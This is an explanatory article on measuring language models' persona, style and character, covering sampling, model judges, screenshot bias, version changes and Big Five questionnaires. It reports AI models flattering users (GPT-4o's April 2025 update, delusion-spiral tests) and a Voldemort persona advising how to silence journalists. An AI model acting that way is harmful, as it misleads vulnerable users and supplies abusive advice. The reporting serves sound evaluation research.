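# Measuring persona, style and character in language models with reproducible evaluations

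## What persona, style and character mean in a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. People describe the manner of a chatbot's answers in the words they use for each other, such as warm, cold, preachy or eager to please. Researchers who try to measure these qualities borrow from personality psychology and the statistical study of writing, but they haven't agreed on terms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how to train models, notes that the field uses the word "persona" all the time while its meaning "stays vague".

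Developers need such measurements because they keep changing how their products write. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a March 2026 update to ChatGPT that cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and another in May that reduced the use of bullet points. OpenAI wrote of an earlier update that year that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", the standard test sets on which developers compare models. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture, that neither OpenAI's offline tests nor its live comparisons between versions had caught the problem.

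Users also care about a model's manner. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers in about a day. People choosing a model for its manner must rely mostly on other people's anecdotes. Researchers who study flattery, or some users' emotional reliance on chatbots, need a usable measure of warmth or deference before they can find out how either affects people.

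### Style, tone, default character and assigned persona

Suppose a user writes, "My bread came out flat again. What am I doing wrong?" A plain reply would be, "The dough probably hasn't risen long enough. Wait until it has nearly doubled in size, then bake it." A sympathetic reply might begin, "Oh, that's frustrating, and nearly every baker has been there," and then give the same advice. A chatbot told to play an old village baker might answer, "Forty years at this oven and I still see it every week. You're rushing the dough, lad. Let it near enough double, then bake."

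The advice hardly changes. *Style* is how a reply is written, apart from what it says, and includes length, formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure. Turning the plain reply into a bulleted list would change little besides its style. *Tone* is the attitude towards the user that a reply conveys. The sympathetic reply differs from the plain one mostly in tone, but it also differs in style, because expressing sympathy makes it more than 50% longer.

 

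Real examples also separate the two imperfectly. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives three answers to a user who asks how apps agree on secret keys. All three explain the same method. OpenAI approves one, faults another for its dry tone, and faults the third for romantic, showy phrasing, which involves vocabulary as much as attitude. Manner can vary even across refusals. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) shows the same question about buying steroids refused sarcastically, caringly and poetically.

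The old baker is an *assigned persona*, a role or identity that someone instructs the model to take on. The *default character* is the set of dispositions a model shows when nobody has told it to play a role. A single reply can't show this character, because the same model could give both the plain and the sympathetic answer. Its default character lies in which kind it tends to give over many messages. A tendency that holds across many different situations is a *trait*.

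*Many Are My Names* (2026) quotes responses from Google's Gemma model with and without a role-play instruction. The default response introduces the model as a large language model from Google DeepMind. The role-play response is in the voice of Lyra Silversong, an archivist who adjusts her spectacles and smooths a velvet robe.

A model that sounds like a persona may not behave like it. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues induced the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, either by placing examples in the conversation or by giving a direct instruction. The model gave its name as Voldemort in both cases, so a test based only on the name would have scored them the same. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model given examples declined to explain, while the model given the instruction recommended turning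 the populace against the journalists.

### Where a default character comes from

Developers begin with *pre-training*, which teaches a network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires some model of the people in the text. In their example story, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself, and a sensible continuation depends on David's motives. A network that has learned to model people in this way can continue text in the voice of many characters.

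*Post-training* then favours one of these characters. It can include practice on curated conversations, training on human ratings and training against written principles. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as teaching the model to play a particular character, the helpful "AI Assistant". A chat is a transcript with marked turns, and the network completes the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines this character without changing that basic picture, though they are unsure how complete the account is. Anthropic, where they work, also doubts that the account will hold equally well for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

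Some companies train for character explicitly. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) outlines the procedure, which the company first used on Claude 3:

1. Researchers write a list of traits as first-person statements, for instance about telling the truth even when it isn't what people want to hear.
2. The model generates user messages that bear on a trait.
3. With the traits in view, it writes several replies to each message.
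4. It ranks its own replies by how well they fit the traits.
5. Those rankings train a preference model, a network that scores replies, and Anthropic uses it to train the traits into Claude.

No human rates the individual replies, but researchers check closely how each trait changes behaviour. Anthropic wants the traits to nudge Claude's general behaviour rather than serve as rules. Outside measurement would still be useful, because the model's ranking of replies by how curious or honest they sound may differ from a user's.

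Written specifications set out what training aims for. Lambert distinguishes Anthropic's 2022 constitution, a list of principles used in training, from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes the intended result, though he thinks the two approaches are converging. The Model Spec is fairly concrete about manner. By default, the assistant should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and it should reply just as casually to a user who opens with "yooooooooo".

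A specification can tell a tester which qualities to look for, but it is poor evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. It attributes the gap to training, which lags behind revisions, teaches some things by accident and can't cover every situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" its ideals.

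The last layer is the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users usually don't see. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational in what it called a system prompt update. ChatGPT users can also choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use, and features such as memory and custom instructions also shape replies. Two people who say they use the same model may therefore be describing different default characters.

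### Why the same model answers differently each time

Replies vary even when every instruction is fixed, because software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, a process called *sampling*. In the flat bread example, the model might give probability 0.6 to opening with "The", 0.3 to "Oh" and 0.1 to "Well". A reply that opens with "Oh" will probably go on to sympathise, so the warmth of the whole answer depends partly on one random draw.

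A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draws are. For a temperature T above zero, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the example become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. This only hides the model's uncertainty, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In the bread example every reply would open with "The", so a tester would miss the sympathetic opening that appears in three out of ten ordinary replies. Testers like the setting because it looks repeatable, but results can still vary. Messing cites work in which variation in the computing infrastructure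 alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature zero.

### What a score contains

Warmth, unlike length, has no unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers because a benchmark measures an abstract quality indirectly, so someone has to define that quality before building the test. The quality a test aims to measure is its *construct*. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and *validity* is how far the score reflects the construct. A bathroom scale that adds five kilos to every reading is reliable but not valid.

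Psychologists developed formal validity checks for tests of things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies several of these checks to language models. A test should cover all the important aspects of what it measures, and its scores should correlate with those of tests for similar things but not with unrelated measures. A warmth test that just counted exclamation marks would fail the first requirement, and one whose scores simply tracked reply length would fail the second. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks and concludes that many are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. That conclusion is too strong for benchmarks that lack only the evidence, since an unchecked test may still be valid.

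Much of the scoring is now done by a *model judge*, a language model that grades other models' replies, often with a *rubric*, the written criteria for a grade. For example, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts covering the Model Spec, including personality and tone, and a short rubric for each. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. To check the rubrics, they compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on sample replies. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

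*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) treats any score of this kind as the sum of the model's average level, the effect of the scenario, chance in generating the reply, the judge's leniency or strictness, and a remainder. Its data include MindEval, a test in which a model conducts ten-turn support sessions with a simulated patient and a judge scores it from 1 to 5 on qualities that include empathy. GPT-5.2 scored 3.39 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and 4.51 when Llama 3.3 70B was. The rankings were more consistent, with four of the five judges putting the five models in the same order. Running more conversations would average out chance variation, but it would not remove the effect of the judge's leniency or strictness.

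The wording of a question and the topic of a conversation also affect the character a test measures. When Berczi and colleagues replaced a leading question with an open one, the measured rate at which a Voldemort persona rationalised its claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to requests kept models close to their default character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from it. A test that used only coding questions would therefore make a model's character look more stable than many users find it.

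High agreement between repeated runs can hide other sources of error. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) had language models rate how well second-language learners' responses suited the social situation. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement. A broader reliability coefficient, which also counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error, was .74. These are different statistics, so the size of the drop is only a rough indication. Longer responses also earned higher ratings, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. If length isn't part of appropriateness, this is a validity problem that repeated runs would reproduce.

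### Whether models have traits at all

Some researchers doubt that there are stable traits to measure. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) links the question to a long-running debate in psychology and philosophy. Situationists hold that personality traits explain less of people's behaviour than most of us assume, and they cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Their critics dispute the experiments or revise the concept of a trait to allow for circumstances. The paper takes no side, but it observes that many moral benchmarks for language models assume stable values.

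*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods for giving models a personality, and *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) cites findings that the same persona prompt can produce quite different behaviour in different contexts. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, treat the Assistant's traits as a main determinant of what a chatbot does. Lu and colleagues take an intermediate position. They find a recognisable default character in each of three models, but say that post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to it.

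Much of the disagreement is about how consistent behaviour must be to count as a trait. If it must be identical everywhere, neither models nor people have traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a looser standard, under which someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays the same. By that standard, a model that answers coding questions briskly but is gentle with grieving users could have a stable character. Large changes in behaviour that the situation doesn't explain, such as between two wordings of the same question, would be better evidence against traits. A test can only find such changes if it includes several situations and more than one wording for each.

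## Why impressions and screenshots mislead

People usually judge a chatbot's manner from a few conversations and from replies that other people chose to post. In August 2026, for example, ChatGPT swore in a chat with a journalist who hadn't used the word himself. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, he called this "a big change in its personality". Colleagues told him they had noticed it too, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads. He may have been right, but he could have found the same evidence if ChatGPT had always sworn occasionally.

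### Striking replies get shared

People post screenshots of replies that are funny, shocking or infuriating, and almost never post ordinary ones. Suppose a model does something odd in 1 of every 1,000 replies. If it writes 100 million replies, 100,000 of them will be odd. If people post screenshots of 1% of those, there will be 1,000 genuine examples online of something that 99.9% of replies don't contain.

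A reader who sees twenty screenshots of a model doing something odd can't infer how often the model does it, because the number of screenshots also depends on how many replies the model writes and how keen people are to post them, and the reader knows neither. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. If a second model does the same odd thing ten times as often but writes a hundredth as many replies, it will produce a tenth as many examples and look better behaved. Searching for examples makes the problem worse, because a search for complaints about swearing mostly finds people who have seen ChatGPT swear.

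### A few chats are a small sample

Someone who tries the model personally instead of relying on screenshots can still be misled by chance. If a model flatters its user in 5% of conversations, the chance that 20 separate conversations contain no flattery is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. More than a third of people who ran this test would conclude that the model doesn't flatter.

The same calculation can also give the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing in 20 chats. Statisticians usually take this to be the rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.14, so twenty clean chats rule out flattery in more than about one conversation in seven, but not lower rates. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs 59 chats if its rate is 5%, and about 3,000 if its rate is 1 in 1,000.

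These figures are valid only if each chat is an independent draw from ordinary use. Twenty chats by one person about one problem on one evening provide less evidence than twenty independent chats.

News stories can rest on even smaller samples. Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) covers an experiment in which ModelCompare, a site for comparing AI models, asked 14 models three times each for their most controversial take on humans. It judged that 35 of the 41 substantive answers shared the theme that people put belonging or a comfortable story ahead of truth. Nine models gave a version of it all three times, and those nine made the headline.

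Three answers are too few to show that those nine models differ from the other five. If all 14 produced the theme at the overall rate of 35 in 41, or about 85%, each would have a 0.62 probability of producing it three times in a row. On average, between eight and nine models would then have a perfect record, which is close to the nine in the headline.

The wording of the question probably mattered too. It asked for controversy and no hedging, and ModelCompare didn't try a neutral version. ModelCompare also grouped the answers by hand, and quite loosely. It included in the shared theme GPT-6.1 Terra's remark that most humans care more about feeling like good people than about doing good, although that is hardly about belonging. The article acknowledges most of these limits, but the headline doesn't mention any of them.

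### One name can cover several systems

A model's manner can depend on how someone reaches it. Researchers usually test models through an *API*, an interface that lets software call a model directly, while most users go through a website or app that adds its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes using 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user sliding into conspiracy theories, mania or delusion. Research assistants scored the replies for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as flattery.

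GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the website's models. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every model. The exact sizes are uncertain because each model had only 14 conversations per route and the two human graders' overall scores correlated at just 0.52. But the pattern held whether humans or a model judge did the scoring.

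Memory is another hidden difference. Kirgis and colleagues used new accounts and temporary chats to exclude it, while ordinary users may bring months of stored memory into each conversation. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* gives an example from a project where several AI agents share a group chat and keep their own memory files. Google's Gemini had recorded dozens of failed clicks as bugs in its computer, so it took the next failed click for a bug as well. Its messages became despondent, and it sent out a plea for help. Tekofsky's sketch of Gemini as a tortured artist therefore describes Gemini with those notes and alongside those other agents.

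Routing can also change which model answers. When GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switch to choose between faster and more thorough models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the switch had broken for part of launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025, 8 August). The switch caused confusion even when it worked. The business professor Ethan Mollick complained that a user asking "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025, 9 August).

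The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can change its dispositions as well as its ability. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved much as if all the advice had been correct, even when three-quarters of it was harmful. With reasoning off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose, so two users with different reasoning settings would have described its character differently.

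Hidden differences can produce contradictory reports. In the summer of 2025, some Claude users complained of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributed the poor answers to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One of them, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

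The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get a run of bad answers while a colleague got none. The assumption of independent draws fails badly in this case, because 20 messages to one faulty server mostly reflect that server's behavior. Reports also differed between platforms. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

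### Models change while their names stay the same

A model's name often outlives the version that people first formed an opinion about. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch a year earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the chronology of the April update that made it flatter users:

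- **24–25 April:** OpenAI rolled out the new version.
- **27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Within a week, someone using "GPT-4o" could have used the old model, a more flattering update, that update with corrective instructions, and then the old model again. OpenAI had expected the update to be a subtle change and hadn't announced it prominently. Its early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. One of them rewarded replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

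The behaviour behind an API name can be equally unstable. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with a mid-August run of the same 14 scenarios. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October the ratio had reversed under the same API name. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in test procedure is an unlikely explanation.

### Expectation and the return of GPT-4o

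People who judged GPT-5 in August 2025 knew which model they were using, and many were angry at losing the old one. VentureBeat reported that users were calling GPT-5 cold and robotic within hours of its launch. A blind comparison, in which people judge replies without knowing which model wrote them, can reduce the effect of that resentment on their judgments.

Soon after GPT-5 launched, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, compared it with GPT-4o. It asked 490 paid evaluators to hold 850 conversations on topics such as venting and life advice. Each evaluator saw replies from both models under random labels. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

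The 5-point gap is too small to support Surge AI's description of it as a "clear preference" for GPT-4o. Its standard error is √((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²)/850), or about 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 6.4 points either way. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 point in GPT-5's favour to 11 points in GPT-4o's. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many evaluators contributed more than one conversation.

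The evaluators' descriptions of the two models differed much more clearly. They marked GPT-4o as having some problem with flattery 9% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5, a gap far too large to be due to chance. They also found GPT-5 more professional and less likely to sound human, though they flagged more than half of each model's responses as robotic. Users were therefore right that ChatGPT's manner had changed, but their anger was poor evidence that most people would prefer the old one.

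VentureBeat reported that, by contrast, a small majority of people who posted their results from an anonymous developer's blind-voting website had preferred GPT-5. People choose whether to post such results, so this is weaker evidence than Surge AI's. The developer had also told both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise voters could easily tell which was which. In blind tests of manner, the quirks that people like or dislike also identify the model, so a tester who removes them may remove the very differences the test is meant to compare.

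Users' expectations can also shift even when the model stays the same. When users complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and users were noticing more of its flaws. This is plausible, but he didn't test it. He also criticized OpenAI for publishing too little about its changes, which left users with no good way to check their suspicions.

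### When a change of manner looks like lost ability

That 2023 argument became famous because a paper seemed to settle it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested dated versions, or *snapshots*, of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. The June version of GPT-4 was much worse than the March version at recognising prime numbers and at producing code that ran without editing. Business Insider reported that the research suggested the model "really is getting dumber".

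*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objects that the paper showed changed behaviour, which needn't mean lost capability, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Every number in the original test was prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always called them prime and the June snapshot nearly always called them composite. On this account, both snapshots were guessing, and only their usual answer differed.

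Chen and colleagues revised the paper that October, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June, which is about what a model would score by always answering "composite". But the March snapshot correctly identified about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, so its answers were better than chance on this set. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics had removed numbers with small factors, while the revised set included many easy cases, such as even numbers.

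A change in how GPT-4 wrote its answers also mattered. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, the March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average and the June snapshot wrote about four, the length of "[No]". Without that request, the March snapshot scored only 60%, so most of its advantage over the June snapshot came from writing out its working.

The coding result is a clearer case of a change in style being mistaken for a loss of ability. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Despite being told to supply only code, the June snapshot had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which made it fail when run directly. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% over the same period.

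Refusals changed as well. In one example, the March snapshot declined an improper request with a paragraph of reasons, while the June snapshot gave a one-line apology. A user might call the newer model ruder or stupider, although both declined. The critics granted that knowing an ability still exists is little comfort to users whose usual prompts no longer bring it out.

### When users and testers were right

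Formal tests can miss faults that people notice. OpenAI's standard tests and a small *A/B test* (a live comparison of versions) missed the flattery in its April 2025 update, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery, and the A/B test measured whether users liked the model. People can like being flattered, so adding participants would have made the result more precise without showing whether the model flattered them. The testers had noticed something that the other measures missed, although they had not measured how often it happened. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations similarly missed the faults that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

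In spring 2026 many Claude Code users complained that the tool had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that some people, including competitors, were accusing Anthropic of degrading it on purpose. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- **Less reasoning by default:** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
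- **Lost reasoning history:** From 26 March, once a session had sat idle for over an hour, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- **Shorter replies:** On 16 April Anthropic told Claude to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

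Developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. The model seemed to have a forgetful character partly because of a fault in the software around it. The brevity instruction, which seemed to concern only style, hurt coding when combined with other prompt changes. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time.

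The users had noticed a real problem but were mostly mistaken about its cause. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally, and the lost history was an accident. But the lower default effort was a deliberate tradeoff, and Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

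Users can also be good at spotting small changes in manner. In December 2026, some noticed that ChatGPT no longer addressed them by name unless asked. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected after telling an earlier model to use names less often.

These cases are weak evidence that hunches are usually right, because companies publish long explanations when a complaint turns out to have a cause and seldom when it doesn't. Anthropic found the early complaints in both 2025 and 2026 hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

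### From an anecdote to a rate

An anecdote is most useful as a source of hypotheses. A single screenshot, if genuine, proves that a model can produce a reply under some conditions. If it comes with the exact prompt, date, product and settings, other people can try to reproduce the reply. It can't show how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody has counted the replies in which the behaviour was absent.

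To turn the swearing story into a measurement, a tester would first have to decide what counts as ChatGPT swearing, then count it in a set of conversations chosen before anyone had seen the replies. A claim that it now swears more would need the same count for an earlier version. If the two rates were 5% and 10%, the tester would need about 435 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

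The tester also needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary between runs. Kaplan calls measuring this a *null test*. Chen and colleagues ran a simple one in 2023, asking each snapshot of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and the June snapshot to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so chance alone couldn't account for the shift.

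## Giving models human personality questionnaires

Psychologists have measured human personality with questionnaires for decades, and a language model can complete one in minutes. Most researchers who test models this way use the *Big Five*, which describes a personality by its levels of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). They often use the 300-statement IPIP-NEO or the 44-statement Big Five Inventory (BFI).

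### From answers to a score

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The tester shows the model a statement, such as "I worry about things", and a scale that usually runs from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.
2. The model picks a number.
3. The tester recodes the answers to *reverse-keyed* items, on which agreement signals less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, while "I worry about things" is *forward-keyed*, because agreement with it signals more of the trait. On a 1–5 scale, the recoded answer is 6 minus the original.
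4. The tester averages the answers for each trait.

Suppose a model answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool" on a 1-to-5 scale. The second item is reverse-scored, so the 2 becomes a 4, and the model's average neuroticism score is 4.

Testers also have to decide whether to present all the statements in one conversation or start a new one for each. A single conversation is closer to how people take the test, but the model's earlier answers stay in its context and can influence later ones. Separate conversations remove that influence, along with most of the clues that a statement comes from a personality test.

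### The case for the questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues made the most systematic early case for this method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, presenting each item separately and recording the answer with the highest probability under the model.

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by how scores vary across many people, so Serapio-García and colleagues needed many "respondents" from each model. They got them by writing 1,250 versions of the prompt. Each combined one of 50 short biographies with one of 25 combinations of instruction and answer scale. In one biography the speaker loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter, and the model had to answer in keeping with that description. They then applied four checks:

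- Answers to items about the same trait should go together. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*, which equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of about 0.81.
- A trait's score on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with the same trait's score on the BFI.
- It should correlate much less with the BFI scores for other traits. They required an average gap of at least 0.40.
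- It should also correlate with 11 tests of related qualities at least as strongly as it does in people.

Some models passed under some prompts, and the evidence was better for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues also shaped the scores by using 104 adjectives to instruct models to show a trait at nine levels. The shaped personality carried over into social media posts the models wrote.

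These results are more informative about assigned personas than about default character. The 1,250 sets of answers differ because the model was playing different people, so a model could pass all four checks by playing each person consistently, regardless of how it behaves without an assigned role. The authors also warn that a model that answers questions about agreeableness reliably may not behave agreeably in other tasks.

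Other researchers have tested models without a biography. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average BFI scores from 20 runs of each of three OpenAI models, alongside published scores for people:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
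| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

The standard deviations between runs of the same model ranged from 0.11 to 0.39, and temperature had little effect on the averages. Psychologists in Mainz got a similar result in German. They questioned seven models ten times each and found that the models' self-descriptions were fairly stable, according to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026). The models also rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human participants did.

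Over longer periods, some models' answers are less stable. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* reports that researchers at the University of Novi Sad found that Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered fairly consistently over time, while GPT-4 and Gemini varied more. Even so, a 2026 review, *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, says the most robust finding in the field is that models have reproducible answer patterns that differ from one model to another.

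### Models describe themselves favourably

Most scores in the table differ from the human average in the direction people would consider flattering. GPT-5's conscientiousness is about 1.6 human standard deviations above the average person's, and its neuroticism is about 1.1 below. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes high openness and agreeableness with low neuroticism as the usual profile of modern models. Early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which the review attributes to unfiltered training text.

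Developers train chatbots to be helpful and patient, so a favourable profile may be partly accurate. It may also come from *social desirability bias*, a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Job applicants do this on personality tests, and *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) tested whether models do too, by varying how many questions from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw. When models saw more questions, and so had better evidence that they were taking a personality test, their scores moved towards the desirable end. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

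A shift that large could account for most of the gap between GPT-5 and the average person, although Salecha tested older models. It also means two testers can get different profiles from the same model just because one asks the questions separately and the other asks them together.

The Eysenck questionnaire includes a "Lie" scale to detect people who present themselves too favourably. Its questions are about small faults that almost everyone has, such as having cheated at a game. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o scores high on this scale and interprets that as social desirability. This inference is weaker for a chatbot than for a person, because a chatbot's denial that it ever cheated at a game may be true.

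Reverse-keyed items don't solve this problem either. A model that gives answers that make it look calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as a calm model would. Salecha found that reversing the questions reduced the bias but didn't remove it, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain it.

### Answers depend on how the tester asks

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts between runs. Using their framework, PERSIST, they gave more than two dozen models the BFI and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with the questions in 250 different orders. In other runs, they used 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the temperature to zero in both cases, so sampling could not explain the variation in responses.

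Reordering the questions alone shifted some scores substantially. The models usually answered one question after another in the same conversation, so a new order also changed which answers came before each question. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. For comparison, a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3.

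Averaging reduces this variation. The BFI has about nine questions per trait, and if the answer to each fluctuated independently by 0.3, their average would fluctuate by only 0.1. The actual fluctuation is probably larger, because one early answer can shift several later ones in the same direction. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", but this claim goes well beyond their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers.

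More surprisingly, they also found that letting models reason before answering usually made the answers less consistent, because a model would write a different justification each time and give a different number based on it. Another surprise was that rewording the questions significantly increased the variation in the four largest models tested this way, but not in the 19 smaller ones. A tester can't assume that a more capable model will answer consistently when the wording changes.

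The language of a questionnaire can matter as much as the model. A September 2026 paper in *Royal Society Open Science* compared five chatbots in English and Chinese. As PCWPlus reports in *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave each chatbot a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 30 times per language, and also tested the French chatbot Le Chat in French. ChatGPT-4o's average openness was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese.

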